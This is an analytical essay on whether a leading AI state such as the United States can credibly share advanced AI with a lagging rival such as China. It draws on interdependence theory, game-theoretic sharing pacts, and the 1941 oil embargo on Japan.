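# Offering Rival States a Share in Advanced AI, and the Fear of Dependence on the Leader

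## What a leading state can offer, and why a rival might refuse

The United States, which leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), has licensed the sale of advanced AI chips to China, its nearest rival, but China has held the chips at the border.

Researchers use the term "benefit sharing" for giving other states access to AI systems, the resources for building them, or the gains they produce. Most writing on the subject concerns poor countries. The harder case is an offer from the leading state, whose AI is the most advanced, to a lagging rival. The leader hopes that a rival with a stake in the results will have less reason to race, sabotage or fight. The rival may fear that accepting would give the leader leverage (the power to extract concessions by threatening to take something away), a means of spying, or a way to keep the rival's own engineers from ever catching up.

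### Fear of falling behind

A state with much better AI than its rivals could expect to gain in weapons design, cyberattack and economic growth. In most technologies, such a lead shrinks as others copy the leader. AI may be different if AI systems come to do much of the research on their own successors, because the leader's better systems would then help it extend its lead. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), suspects that this process, recursive self-improvement, may matter more to the contest between the two countries than computing power or efficient engineering. A rival government that believes this has a dangerous incentive to act early, even if the belief is false, because it would expect stopping the leader, for example by corrupting a training run or striking a data centre, to be harder next year than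 this year.

An offer to share benefits can leave a rival with less to lose by coming second. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that if the leader's promise is credible, a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking a share of the benefits than by running a risky, winner-takes-all race. They also imagine a very dominant leader sharing benefits with competitors, under conditions, to assure them that their basic economic and security interests will be protected. They concede that a programme for competing states would be politically harder and pose greater security risks than one for poor countries.

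Dennis and colleagues make the argument in words, but a rough inequality shows where it can fail. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the lagging state's chance of winning it, and c the cost of racing, accidents included. Count losing as zero. Let S be the value of the share on offer, q the chance that the leader keeps its word, and D the position of a state that has run down its own industry and then loses the share as well. The lagging state does better to accept if

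qS + (1 − q)D > pV − c

In an invented example, a rival state values winning the race at 100, has a one in five chance of winning and would spend 5 on racing, so racing is worth 15 to it. An offer worth 40 is much better if the leader keeps its word. But if a broken promise would leave the state at −20, accepting makes sense only if it thinks the leader is at least 58 per cent likely to keep its word. If the state can keep its own industry going, so that betrayal leaves it at zero, 38 per cent is enough, though the leader then gets less in return because the rival is still partly in the race.

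If the offer instead consists of technology that doubles the lagging state's own chance of winning, racing is worth 35 to that state. With betrayal again at −20, it would have to be 92 per cent confident that it won't be betrayed before it would prefer to stop. It may take the technology and race. Dennis and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing narrows the gap and draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

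### Seven kinds of offer

How much trust an offer requires depends on its form, in particular whether the supplier can withdraw the benefit, whether the supplier can observe how the recipient uses it, and whether it helps the recipient build its own version. These considerations apply to satellites and reactor fuel as well as to AI.

| Offer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier observe its use? | Does it help the recipient build its own AI? |
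|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Yes, closely | A little; the terms may forbid it |
| Downloadable weights | No, only later versions | No, if the recipient runs them on its own machines | Yes |
| Chips | Not after delivery, but it can stop new deliveries and support | Hardly, unless the chips report back | Yes, more than anything else here |
| Rented compute | Yes, at once | Partly: the amount and type of work | Yes, while the rental lasts |
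| Share of ownership | Yes, by freezing or seizing the shares | There is little use to observe | Only if know-how comes with it |
| Money | Future payments, and deposits within its reach | Little | Only if someone will sell the inputs |
| Finished products, such as medicines | Future deliveries | Little | No |

Hosted access means using a model that runs on its supplier's computers, as with an ordinary chatbot. The supplier can log each request and close the account. Dennis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country builds its public services and growth on a foreign model, and the supplying state then threatens to revoke access unless the country adopts some policy. A contract banning work on competing models would make leaving even harder. Hosted access is the easiest kind of offer to revoke, but even this would have been a change of policy for China as of January 2025, when ChatGPT,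 Gemini and Claude all excluded it from their lists of supported countries.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model without its maker and adapt it. Dennis and colleagues point out that in practice nobody can recall capabilities once they have spread this way. This would appeal to a suspicious recipient, but it is also why a leader would hesitate to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

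A leading state can offer compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, as chips or as rented access. Chips sit in the recipient's own buildings, while rented compute stays in someone else's data centre. Dennis and colleagues see the provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw rented compute as an advantage, but it would be a rival's main objection. The provider can also classify the work that customers run, to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Future chips might have similar controls built into the hardware, which would remove much of the difference between owning and renting, but this needs much more research.

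Shares in AI companies could appeal to a state that fears losing, because they pay most if the leader's companies come to dominate the economy. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy such shares and distribute the dividends internationally, as a kind of insurance. They also cover the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies pledge in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on anything, but it mostly takes the form of a promise. In 2023, they note, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and a rival could hardly count on better treatment than poor countries have received.

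A leading state can share the benefits of advanced AI by supplying finished products while keeping the method of making them to itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations. Their patients benefited, but other surgeons could not use the forceps. Volvo, by contrast, filed an open patent on the three-point seat belt so that any carmaker could copy it for free. A leading state could share an AI-designed medicine either as pills or as a published recipe, but it could later withdraw only the pills. Neither would teach a rival to build the AI that found the medicine. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish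 from any right to a say in governing it. Shipments of medicine could fully satisfy that claim without giving a rival government any say in how the AI is governed.

### Who can afford to stop

The worry about withdrawal is much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman gave it its classic form in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a state directly, by supplying things it needs, including for war, and also gives it influence over its partners. Any sovereign government can stop trading, so the side that would suffer less from a stoppage can win concessions from the other by threatening one. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought so much of south-eastern Europe's farm produce, on such good terms, that the sellers had no comparable buyers elsewhere.

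When an exchange ends, a country stands to lose roughly what it gained from it. A better offer therefore creates more dependence, and generosity alone cannot reassure a rival. Economists have begun to measure the power that comes from such dependence. According to Harvard's *When Global Trade Is About More Than Money* (2025), a working paper by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu finds that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Chinese officials presumably know from experience how a state can use its partners' dependence to influence them.

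A leading state with geopolitical aims may consider other states' dependence an advantage, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a short essay by Clare, Manning and Dennis that shares its title with the longer study. That study describes how a leader could also restrict technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. American export controls (legal limits on supplying goods or services abroad) already covered advanced chips for China, so Beijing could easily see a chip licence as an example of this tactic. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suspect that the word "sharing" disguises dependency. They are concerned with poorer countries caught between Washington and Beijing, and these countries have fewer ways to escape dependence than China does.

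*Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, distinguishes between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts before a country has changed its policies, while vulnerability is how much it still hurts afterwards, which depends on what alternatives the country has. Two countries may each import 35 per cent of their oil and feel the same shock when the price jumps. If one can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other can't, they are equally sensitive, but the second is far more vulnerable. A supplier's lasting power comes from the buyer's vulnerability rather than its sensitivity.

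One of their examples is a trade between rivals, the Soviet purchases of American grain between 1972 and 1975. The purchases pushed up American prices sharply, so the United States was highly sensitive to the trade, but it had tolerable alternatives, such as storing the grain or sending more abroad as food aid. The main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The Soviet Union was therefore more vulnerable, which gave Washington the advantage. But Washington could use the trade as a bargaining tool only while the government, rather than the interest groups that profited from more trade, controlled the policy. The same condition applies to chips, because a chip company with a large Chinese business has a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off. Such lobbying weakens the threat of a cut-off and might make the offer a little less frightening to China.

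If a supplier switched off a hosted AI model that a country's hospitals and ministries relied on, the country's sensitivity would be the disruption in the first weeks, and its vulnerability would be the loss that remained after they had moved to another model. A state that refuses foreign chips may buy worse domestic ones now to become less vulnerable later, because its orders help fund the development of a domestic substitute. On this view, refusal can be rational even when the foreign product is better and cheaper and the supplier does not currently intend to cut anyone off.

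Keohane and Nye warn that attempts to exploit vulnerability provoke counterstrategies, which may be violent. After the United States embargoed Japan in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The case also matters to trade expectations theory, which links the risk of war to a state's beliefs about its future access to trade.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine whole networks rather than pairs of countries. Users tend to join a network where others already are, so traffic comes to flow through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut off an adversary or penalise those who use the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

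Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they worried about depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 SWIFT had created a much larger dependence than the one its founders wanted to avoid. It connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its allies could together use it both to monitor payments and to exclude institutions.

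A state that controls a hub also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could oblige internet companies to hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they shut other countries out. A company that hosts AI can do both, since it keeps the logs and can cut off access. Whether a government can make the company do either depends on that government's own law.

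Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman think instead that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, but they exempt goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure. This exemption seems to apply to some parts of AI but not others. Dennis and colleagues note that single companies dominate key steps in making chips, with ASML dominant in lithography machines and Nvidia in advanced design. More companies make models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Qi recalls that after the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success in 2025, some in the industry thought models were turning into a commodity. If they were right, access to an American model would give Washington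 very little leverage over anyone.

### The distance between American and Chinese AI in autumn 2026

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models from autumn 2026 vary, largely because the tests differ. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily on 9 October, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis added harder software and research tasks to its index, along with more unpublished questions. Qi reports that on the new version Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, down from fourth on the old version. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, measures the gap in time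 and writes that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

A patient government could tolerate a nine-month lag if it expected the lag to stay at nine months. China would then be sensitive to losing American models but not very vulnerable, and it could refuse hosted access without giving up much. If Qi is right about recursive self-improvement, refusing would do China more harm each year, and so would accepting access and then losing it.

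## Proposals to share advanced AI with a lagging rival

Researchers and company executives have written most of the proposals for sharing AI with a rival. The proposals differ mainly in how far ahead they expect the leading state to be when it makes its offer. A state that has nearly won can ask its rival to stop competing in return for a share of the results, but if either side could still win, both have to make concessions.

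### Offers from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a deal for China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expects superintelligence to be militarily decisive, so he wants the United States and its allies to build a commanding lead and approach China only once it is clear to everyone that they will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese leaders would agree because they would have no better option, and he hopes the offer would dissuade them from a last-ditch attack on the American effort. The proposal relies on American superiority to hold China to the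 deal and includes no means of holding the United States to it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a lead, even if only a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both compare their offers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that supplied civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The coalition's worst adversaries would be the last to join, when they were so isolated and outmatched that they would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. By then, though, China would have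 spent years under export controls learning to do without American technology, so it would need the offer less and have more reason to distrust it.

Amodei offered China less in his essays of autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The last of his plan's three steps is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restated this step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and added that authoritarian states must not build AI first. On these terms China would get a slower and perhaps safer American programme, but it would stay behind. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic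 CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it a "grave danger".

### Paying a rival to join an agreement

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how the United States could use the gains from AI to reward other states for joining an agreement. Allies might get monitored access to unreleased models in return for stopping the spread of AI weapons at home. Competitors might get AI models built for narrow, defensive purposes if they stopped certain high-risk development and did not steal the weights of American models.

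The essay distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. Access to a monitored chatbot is benefit sharing, while unmonitored access to the best American models is power sharing. The line is blurry, since a large enough payment that nobody can take back also shifts power. But the distinction matters because ordinary benefits probably wouldn't be enough if Washington wanted China to give up its most advanced AI work altogether. China could end up with little in return for a very large concession.

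*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests making such a deal believable through outside inspectors, formal treaties, and valuables held in escrow that a cheating state would forfeit. It also suggests small steps that either side can reverse. For instance, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke the agreement.

### Offers between near equals

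Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, note that copying a model costs almost nothing. If each country shared its best model with the other, the lagging country could catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But a promise alone is not credible, because a government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

Goldstein and Salib propose instead that the two countries merge a leading laboratory from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. Researchers from the two countries would work side by side, and knowledge would constantly leak between them, which Goldstein and Salib consider an advantage. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries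 would split the compute for inference (running the finished models) roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a state that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

In a joint laboratory, both countries would reach each advance together, so neither would have to trust the other to share after winning. The arrangement works only while the laboratory stays ahead of every other project, including secret ones. Anthropic, in an essay on two possible outcomes by 2028, puts the democracies well ahead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The United States would give up much of that lead in an equal split. The location of the chips would also matter a great deal, because a government can seize or switch off computers on its own soil, whoever owns them. Earlier jointly owned satellite and nuclear fuel projects faced a similar problem.

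Goldstein and Salib take a harder line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026). They argue that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a deal between the two governments. In its scenario *AI 2040*, joint action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause its AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Aschenbrenner wants Washington to secure victory before making any concession.

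### A pact that can enforce itself

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether two states could keep a sharing agreement that no higher authority can enforce. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

The model has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of discoveries in ordinary, or "basic", AI, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which produces a new discovery with a fixed probability but can also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery that advances the frontier has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser suffers a loss. Basic discoveries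 also yield a benefit every period. The two states split the value of a discovery they both have, while the leader keeps the whole value of one that the laggard lacks.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research and so gives up its chance at transformative AI. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares one older discovery, which keeps the gap at G. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, the pact ends permanently and the two resume racing. The leader is guaranteed to win. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and because the leader has already tested what it shares, both suffer fewer accidents.

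The pact is enforceable because sharing technology keeps the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to resume racing. If the leader paid the laggard in money instead, its lead would grow each year. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind for its threat to worry the leader, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing shortly before that point. A leader that foresaw the laggard's move would stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal could collapse from the start.

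Stafford and Trager mention hosted access through a programming interface as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Hosted access seems to have the same weakness as money, because the recipient's own knowledge doesn't grow while the leader's does. A rival therefore has the least reason to trust the forms of sharing that a leader would find safest.

### How large the gap can be

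Stafford and Trager show that a very large gap makes a race easiest to avoid only if basic discoveries are not worth too much. Below a certain value per discovery, which they call α\*, any sufficiently large gap can prevent a race, either because the leader shares or because the laggard drops out. Above α\*, a distant laggard keeps racing for the basic discoveries, and a leader that no longer fears losing will not share. A pact is then possible, if at all, only when G lies between a lower limit G′ and an upper limit G″. Such a range exists if discoveries come often enough, if their value is above α\* but not too high, if each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, and if the stakes of the race are high enough.

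In the paper's numerical example, a period of research costs 1 and has a 40 per cent chance of yielding a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and a new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner of the race gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 a period to itself and another 0.25 to its rival. Both states discount the future by 5 per cent a period.

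Even a laggard too far behind to win gains 0.45 a period for ever from each discovery it duplicates, which is worth about 8.6 today. At a 40 per cent chance of success, a period of research gains it about 3.4 and loses it 1.25, including accidents, so it never drops out. The leader can gain an extra 0.45 a period by keeping a new discovery to itself, but doing so sets off a race that it might lose. The chances of winning in the table follow from the example's values, and the choices are Stafford and Trager's results.

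| Laggard's starting position | Its chance of winning an open race | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery behind | 35% | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries behind | 24% | Accept | Share | Pact |
| 3 discoveries behind | 17% | Accept | Withhold | Race |

The laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up when the gap is one, and when the gap is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to prefer keeping its discoveries.

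Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If the loss from defeat is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would give up transformative AI whatever the size of the gap, but the leader fears defeat so little that it never shares. If basic discoveries are valuable enough, no gap makes agreement possible.

Nobody knows how to count discoveries in the real world, and Stafford and Trager leave that problem aside. They do suggest that a treaty could require the leader to share all its research up to a certain date. If China is nine months behind, the United States could in principle keep the gap at nine months by sharing research that is nine months old. No one can say whether a nine-month gap lies inside the middle range, and the American and Chinese governments could easily disagree about it.

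Agreements in the model can survive imperfect inspection for some parameter values, for example when the breakthrough is a long way off. This holds in one extension where the laggard can do research in secret, and in another where the leader can hide its discoveries and shares on a fixed schedule instead. With a fixed schedule, though, an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

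Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb, several of them capable of building one within a decade, objected to being permanently divided from those that had it. The superpowers then added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them, but alliances and security guarantees also contributed to this result. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain, noting that the United States was also willing to help some states outside it. Stafford and Trager also caution that states under a great power's protection will take risks in giving up a technology that a great power, such as China,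 would not.

### What a loser still gains

Giving the loser a share of the benefits can make an AI race safer even if it does not stop the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The paper calls e "enmity". At e = 1, a loser gets nothing from a rival's success. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, so every team takes full precautions. In an invented example, a careful team has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally careful rival. Cutting corners would raise that chance to 60 per cent, but if the team won, its AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the loser gets nothing, cutting corners scores an average of 0.54, against 0.50 for caution. If the loser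 gets half the value of winning, caution scores 0.75, against 0.74 for cutting corners. Caution scores higher whenever the loser's share is above 40 per cent.

### Would the offer outlast the leader's victory?

The loser would receive that share only after the winner had won, when the loser would be least able to enforce the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges that treaties, reputation and penalties might secure a promise in the near term, but that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could break almost any commitment with little consequence. The rival may refuse a deal that would otherwise suit both sides merely because it believes the leader could break its promise.

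Aschenbrenner's plan is the most exposed to this objection, because Washington would make the offer when China could no longer punish a broken promise. An optimist could reply that by then AI would have made the United States so rich that it could supply medicines or money to a former rival for a tiny fraction of its income. That may well be true of medicines, but it gives China no assurance about its security, and the supply would still give Washington leverage.

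Stafford and Trager's pact avoids the difficulty because the leader promises less. The leader shares basic technology during the race, while the laggard can still retaliate, but never shares the last discovery. Once the leader has transformative AI, the model allows no further moves and the laggard suffers the harm of having lost. This is a reasonable bargain for a state that expects to lose anyway and thinks it can tolerate the result. A government that expects defeat to mean permanent subordination might attack the leader's data centres instead, but the model leaves out sabotage and war. Of these proposals, the joint laboratory comes closest to solving the problem because it gives both countries transformative AI at the same time, though it also requires the most from the leader.

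### Would sharing speed the rival up?

Anthropic argues for withholding advanced AI, on the grounds that America and its allies already hold a strong position and mainly need to avoid squandering it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Even monitored access can help a rival, whose developers may train their own models on the answers they get.

A leader can limit this risk by weakening the offer. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to do so: providing a model one to three generations old, slowing it down, capping the number of copies, or renting out compute for running models but not for training them. A model two generations old may still be better than anything else on the market, but a rival only nine months behind would probably already have a better one. The safest offers to China are therefore likely to be the least tempting, although Washington could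 still offer narrow tools where the American lead is larger.

Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard's stock of technology instead grows on average as fast as it would have through its own research, so sharing does not speed it up. But they assume that a state's chance of making a discovery doesn't depend on how much it already knows. That assumption looks weaker now that AI is doing part of the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If so, an older model would speed up discovery for a laggard that secretly broke the pact, and the leader might want to hold back the models that made its offer worth accepting.

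The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's 1974 nuclear test showed the danger, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements before helping them. Assistance seems more dangerous without such a condition.

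### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

No government appears to have formally offered a rival a share in its advanced AI in return for leaving the race. The United States has licensed chip sales to China, but these are commercial and do not require China to stop developing AI.

AI was on the agenda when President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment on the American account. Xi said that AI must develop under human control. The economic terms included Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal and lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction. The two governments also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (*Trump,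 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

None of these terms gives China a share in American models, compute or AI profits. An incident channel may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't make being behind in AI more attractive. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. An offer to share AI at any of these meetings would go well beyond what the White House announced in September.

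## The oil embargo on Japan and the theory of trade expectations

An American offer of AI to China would give China something new to lose. Japan was in a similar position before the Pacific war. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which opposed its conquests in Asia. The US government stopped the sales in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked that December. The political scientist Dale Copeland developed a theory of trade and war that tries to explain such cases, and he and others have since applied it to AI chips.

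### From a lapsed treaty to an embargo

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and that 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. CIMSEC, an American naval think tank, puts Japan's consumption at about 21 million barrels in 1931 and more than 32 million in 1941. The only other large, convenient supplier was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan's leaders wanted an empire partly to end this dependence, but their war in China, which began in 1937, used so much fuel that it made the dependence worse.

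The United States restricted trade with Japan in stages. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end the two countries' 1911 trade treaty, which lapsed the following January. In July 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt stopped sales of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and some grades of steel and scrap iron. He banned all scrap iron exports to Japan in September, added iron ore and steel in December, and added copper and several other metals in January 1941. Ordinary oil still flowed under licence. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, a 1941 State Department document, explained that a full embargo would tend to make Japan use force against British or Dutch possessions while American forces were not ready to fight in two oceans.

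In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, which put its forces within reach of the East Indies. Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese importers then needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their dollars. Record argues that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil moving, and quotes him describing the freeze as a noose that he could "jerk now and then". But hard-line officials, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every application. After returning from a conference with Churchill in August, Roosevelt discovered that no oil was leaving but let the refusals stand, for reasons that remain unclear. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

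Acheson thought that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Bacon thought that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for now, to respond to an embargo by moving against the East Indies.

### How the cut-off entered the decision for war

Japan had enough oil in stock for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and for much less if it launched a major campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the director of the planning board, told a conference before the emperor that the stocks would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, estimated that the military's supply would run out in two years. By either estimate, Japan would grow weaker every month while the United States rearmed. Tojo feared that if Japan did nothing, it would become a third-class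 nation within two or three years.

Washington would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the Americans would demand Manchuria as well. Record adds that a smaller deal providing just enough American oil for Japan to get by would also have been unacceptable, because Japan would still have depended on Washington's goodwill. Japan decided to seize the oil of the East Indies instead. Its leaders believed this would mean war with the United States, so they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect the campaign further south.

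### Copeland's theory

Liberal theorists argue that trade prevents war because fighting would destroy something both sides value. Realists, who start from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another, argue that dependence invites war because a state that imports something vital has a reason to seize the source. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, finds that neither view fits the two world wars. In 1914 the European powers were trading more than ever and fought anyway, which counts against the liberal view. But they had also traded heavily for the previous thirty years, so dependence alone cannot explain why war came when it did. Germany and Japan depended on other countries more in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, yet they turned to war only in the later period.

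Copeland argues that leaders act on the trade they expect. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, while one that expects a cut-off may decide to fight before it gets weaker. Before 1914, Germany had plenty of trade, but its leaders thought the other powers would soon shut it out. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had little trade with the West, but it expected much more and became easier to deal with. That expectation faded after Watergate, when Congress reasserted its power and the White House could no longer deliver what it had promised. In a review of Copeland's later book, Hu (2021) classes the theory as broadly realist because it assumes that states seek security above all.

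Copeland measures dependence against the position of a state that has never traded. In his example, the state's economy would produce 100 units without trade and 110 with open trade. But once it has specialised and built its industry around imports, a cut-off would reduce output to 85. Compared with never trading, the state therefore gains 10 from open trade or loses 15 if it is cut off. The value it expects from trade can lie anywhere between +10 and −15, depending on how likely it thinks a cut-off is.

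A formula makes the reasoning easier to follow:

E = pB − (1 − p)C

E is the expected value of trade, B is the benefit of trade, and C is the cost of being cut off. Here p is the chance that trade continues, rather than the chance of winning a race. E is positive only if p is greater than C/(B + C), which is 60 per cent in Copeland's example.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 10 from a foreign supply, would lose 20 if it stopped, and thinks the supply is 70 per cent likely to continue.

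| | Benefit (B) | Cost of a cut-off (C) | E when p is 70% | p needed for E to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 20 | +1 | Above 67% |
| After the state comes to rely on the supply | 10 | 40 | −5 | Above 80% |
| If the benefit grows as well | 15 | 40 | −1.5 | Above 73% |

In the second row the supplier is as trustworthy as before, but the state has reorganised more of its economy around the supply. A 50% larger benefit doesn't make up for the extra risk, so the state would now be better off if it had never started. A state that depends more on the supply therefore needs a more credible promise from the supplier.

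A state with a negative E will not necessarily go to war, because it also has to consider what it would get by fighting. If E is −5, the state will put up with the bad trading relationship when it values a war at −8, but will prefer war when it values one at −3. Copeland expects the value of war to rise with a state's strength relative to its target. In 1941 Japan could reach weakly defended colonies, although its leaders saw little chance of winning a long war against the United States.

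A dependent state can often improve its prospects by making concessions, but the supplier may demand more than the state can accept. Japan would have had to give up its empire in China to get American oil, and it thought that was too much. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes a related problem, in which a strong state that fears a weaker state's growth may hold that growth back and cannot easily promise not to. The weaker state may then fight, even though it is rising and will probably lose, because victory would leave it free to grow.

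### The evidence and its critics

In a 2015 book, also called *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved towards war or crisis, or ended a long rivalry. He judged that trade and investment played an important part in 30 of them. His theory explained at least some of what happened in 65 per cent of the 40 periods, against 28 per cent for the realist view and 7 per cent for the liberal one. More than one theory can help explain the same case. Among the 30 periods in which trade mattered, the figure for his theory was 87 per cent. Copeland gave these figures in a reply to three reviewers, published in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016).

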